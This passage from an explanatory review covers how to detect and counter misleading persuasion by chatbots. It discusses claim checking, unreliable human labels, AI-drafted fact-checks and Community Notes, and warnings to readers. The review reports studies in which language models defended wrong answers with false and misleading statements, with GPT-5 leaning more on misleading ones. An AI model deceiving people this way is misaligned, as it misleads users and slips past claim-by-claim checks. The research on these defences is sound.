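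More rigorous logic does not remove the problem. Mishra and colleagues cite the objection that a logically sound claim can mislead when readers infer more than its premises support. They also report mixed evidence on whether splitting texts into claims helps, since splitting can introduce errors. Formal methods work better for arithmetic. One system that checked financial claims against company filings accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92.

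### When people do the checking

People also find misleading statements hard to identify. Jones and colleagues had two researchers independently label features of 140 conversations in which someone argued for an assigned answer to a factual question. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.48 and 0.86 for most features, such as flattery or false statements, but 0.36 for misleading statements. This disagreement also matters for automatic checks, since developers need reliable human labels to train and test them.

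GPT-5.5 then labelled all 3,563 conversations. When a model's case included misleading statements, its odds of persuading someone who disagreed were about 1.5 times as high. If 60% of people were persuaded without such statements, for example, about 69% would be persuaded with them. But misleading statements in the opening message did not predict success once the researchers accounted for how the other person had begun. Some of the association may therefore come from models making such statements to people who were already changing their minds. The labels are also unreliable, which is another reason for caution.

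A check for false claims would still have caught most of the deception in these conversations. When models defended a wrong answer, 94% of their conversations contained a false statement and 68% a misleading one. But such a check would have missed that the newer model, GPT-5, relied more on misleading statements. On comparable questions, GPT-5 used them in 84% of conversations in which it defended a wrong answer, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5, while false statements were about equally common.

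Editors can correct problems that no fact-checker looks for, such as the missing context and stock phrases that experts fixed in Martone and colleagues' counterspeech drafts. But at five minutes a reply, editing 1,000 replies would take about 83 hours. If a detector flagged 15% of the drafts and editors read only those, they would need 12.5 hours, but they would never see a draft that misled through true statements unless the detector happened to flag it for another reason.

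Judging whether a text misleads can take more than one reader. Yi's human annotators checked every label a model proposed. About 35% of the messages received a second check, and 15% received a third. A campaign could check a few important posts this carefully, but the operator of a chatbot with millions of users could have people check only a sample of its answers.

### Fact-checks and notes shown to readers

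A platform can show readers a fact-check beside a text instead of blocking it. Early results for fact-checks written by AI were discouraging. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political headlines with verdicts from an early version of ChatGPT. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by people did. People believed true headlines less when the model labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

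Current models are more accurate, which should reduce the first kind of harm. The second kind may persist, because an honest checker will sometimes be unsure. The tailored corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked much better, but under unusually favourable conditions.

Community Notes are short comments that users add to posts on X. AI systems have been able to draft notes since 2025, but X displays a note only if human contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This screening should remove many notes that are plainly wrong or partisan, but these contributors can still agree that a mistaken note is helpful.

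Notes can also address a post's selection of facts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines notes displayed under posts whose central claim an independent fact-check had judged accurate. It separates notes that call the claim false from notes that add missing context or object to what the post implies. The first kind may reflect an error by the raters, while the others may supply what a claim-by-claim check leaves out.

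### Warning readers in advance

A warning can be given before anyone finds the error. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short message explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two preregistered experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with a model that tried to change their political views. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5 in the second. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take.

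Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In absolute terms the reduction was modest, about two points on a 100-point scale. Naming the model's side had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. Together with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results on disclosure, these findings suggest that people become more resistant when they learn that a chatbot may be trying to influence them, which a plain AI label doesn't tell them.

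A chatbot can still persuade people who have clear evidence that it is unreliable. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students learned after each conversation whether the chatbot had been right. Those whose chatbot had been wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet it still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question, which they felt unsure about. In three of the experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who knew more about the subject were not.

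Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in generative AI overall. Trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100, though the data are compatible with a fall of up to about 2.4 points. Every chatbot in their experiments was trying to persuade, and the experiments did not compare accurate conversations with misleading ones, so they don't show whether people kept their trust in accurate answers. There is some reason for concern, because DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias made a chatbot less effective at correcting misconceptions.

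Whether a warning helps therefore depends on how often conversations would mislead people. Suppose nine conversations in ten move people 10 points towards the truth and the tenth moves them 10 points away, for an average gain of 8 points. A warning that halved every effect would cut that gain to 4 points. If the proportions were reversed, the same warning would cut an average loss of 8 points to 4. A general warning makes most sense where misleading persuasion is common, such as on an anonymous campaign's chatbot. It could do harm on a health agency's well-checked chatbot.
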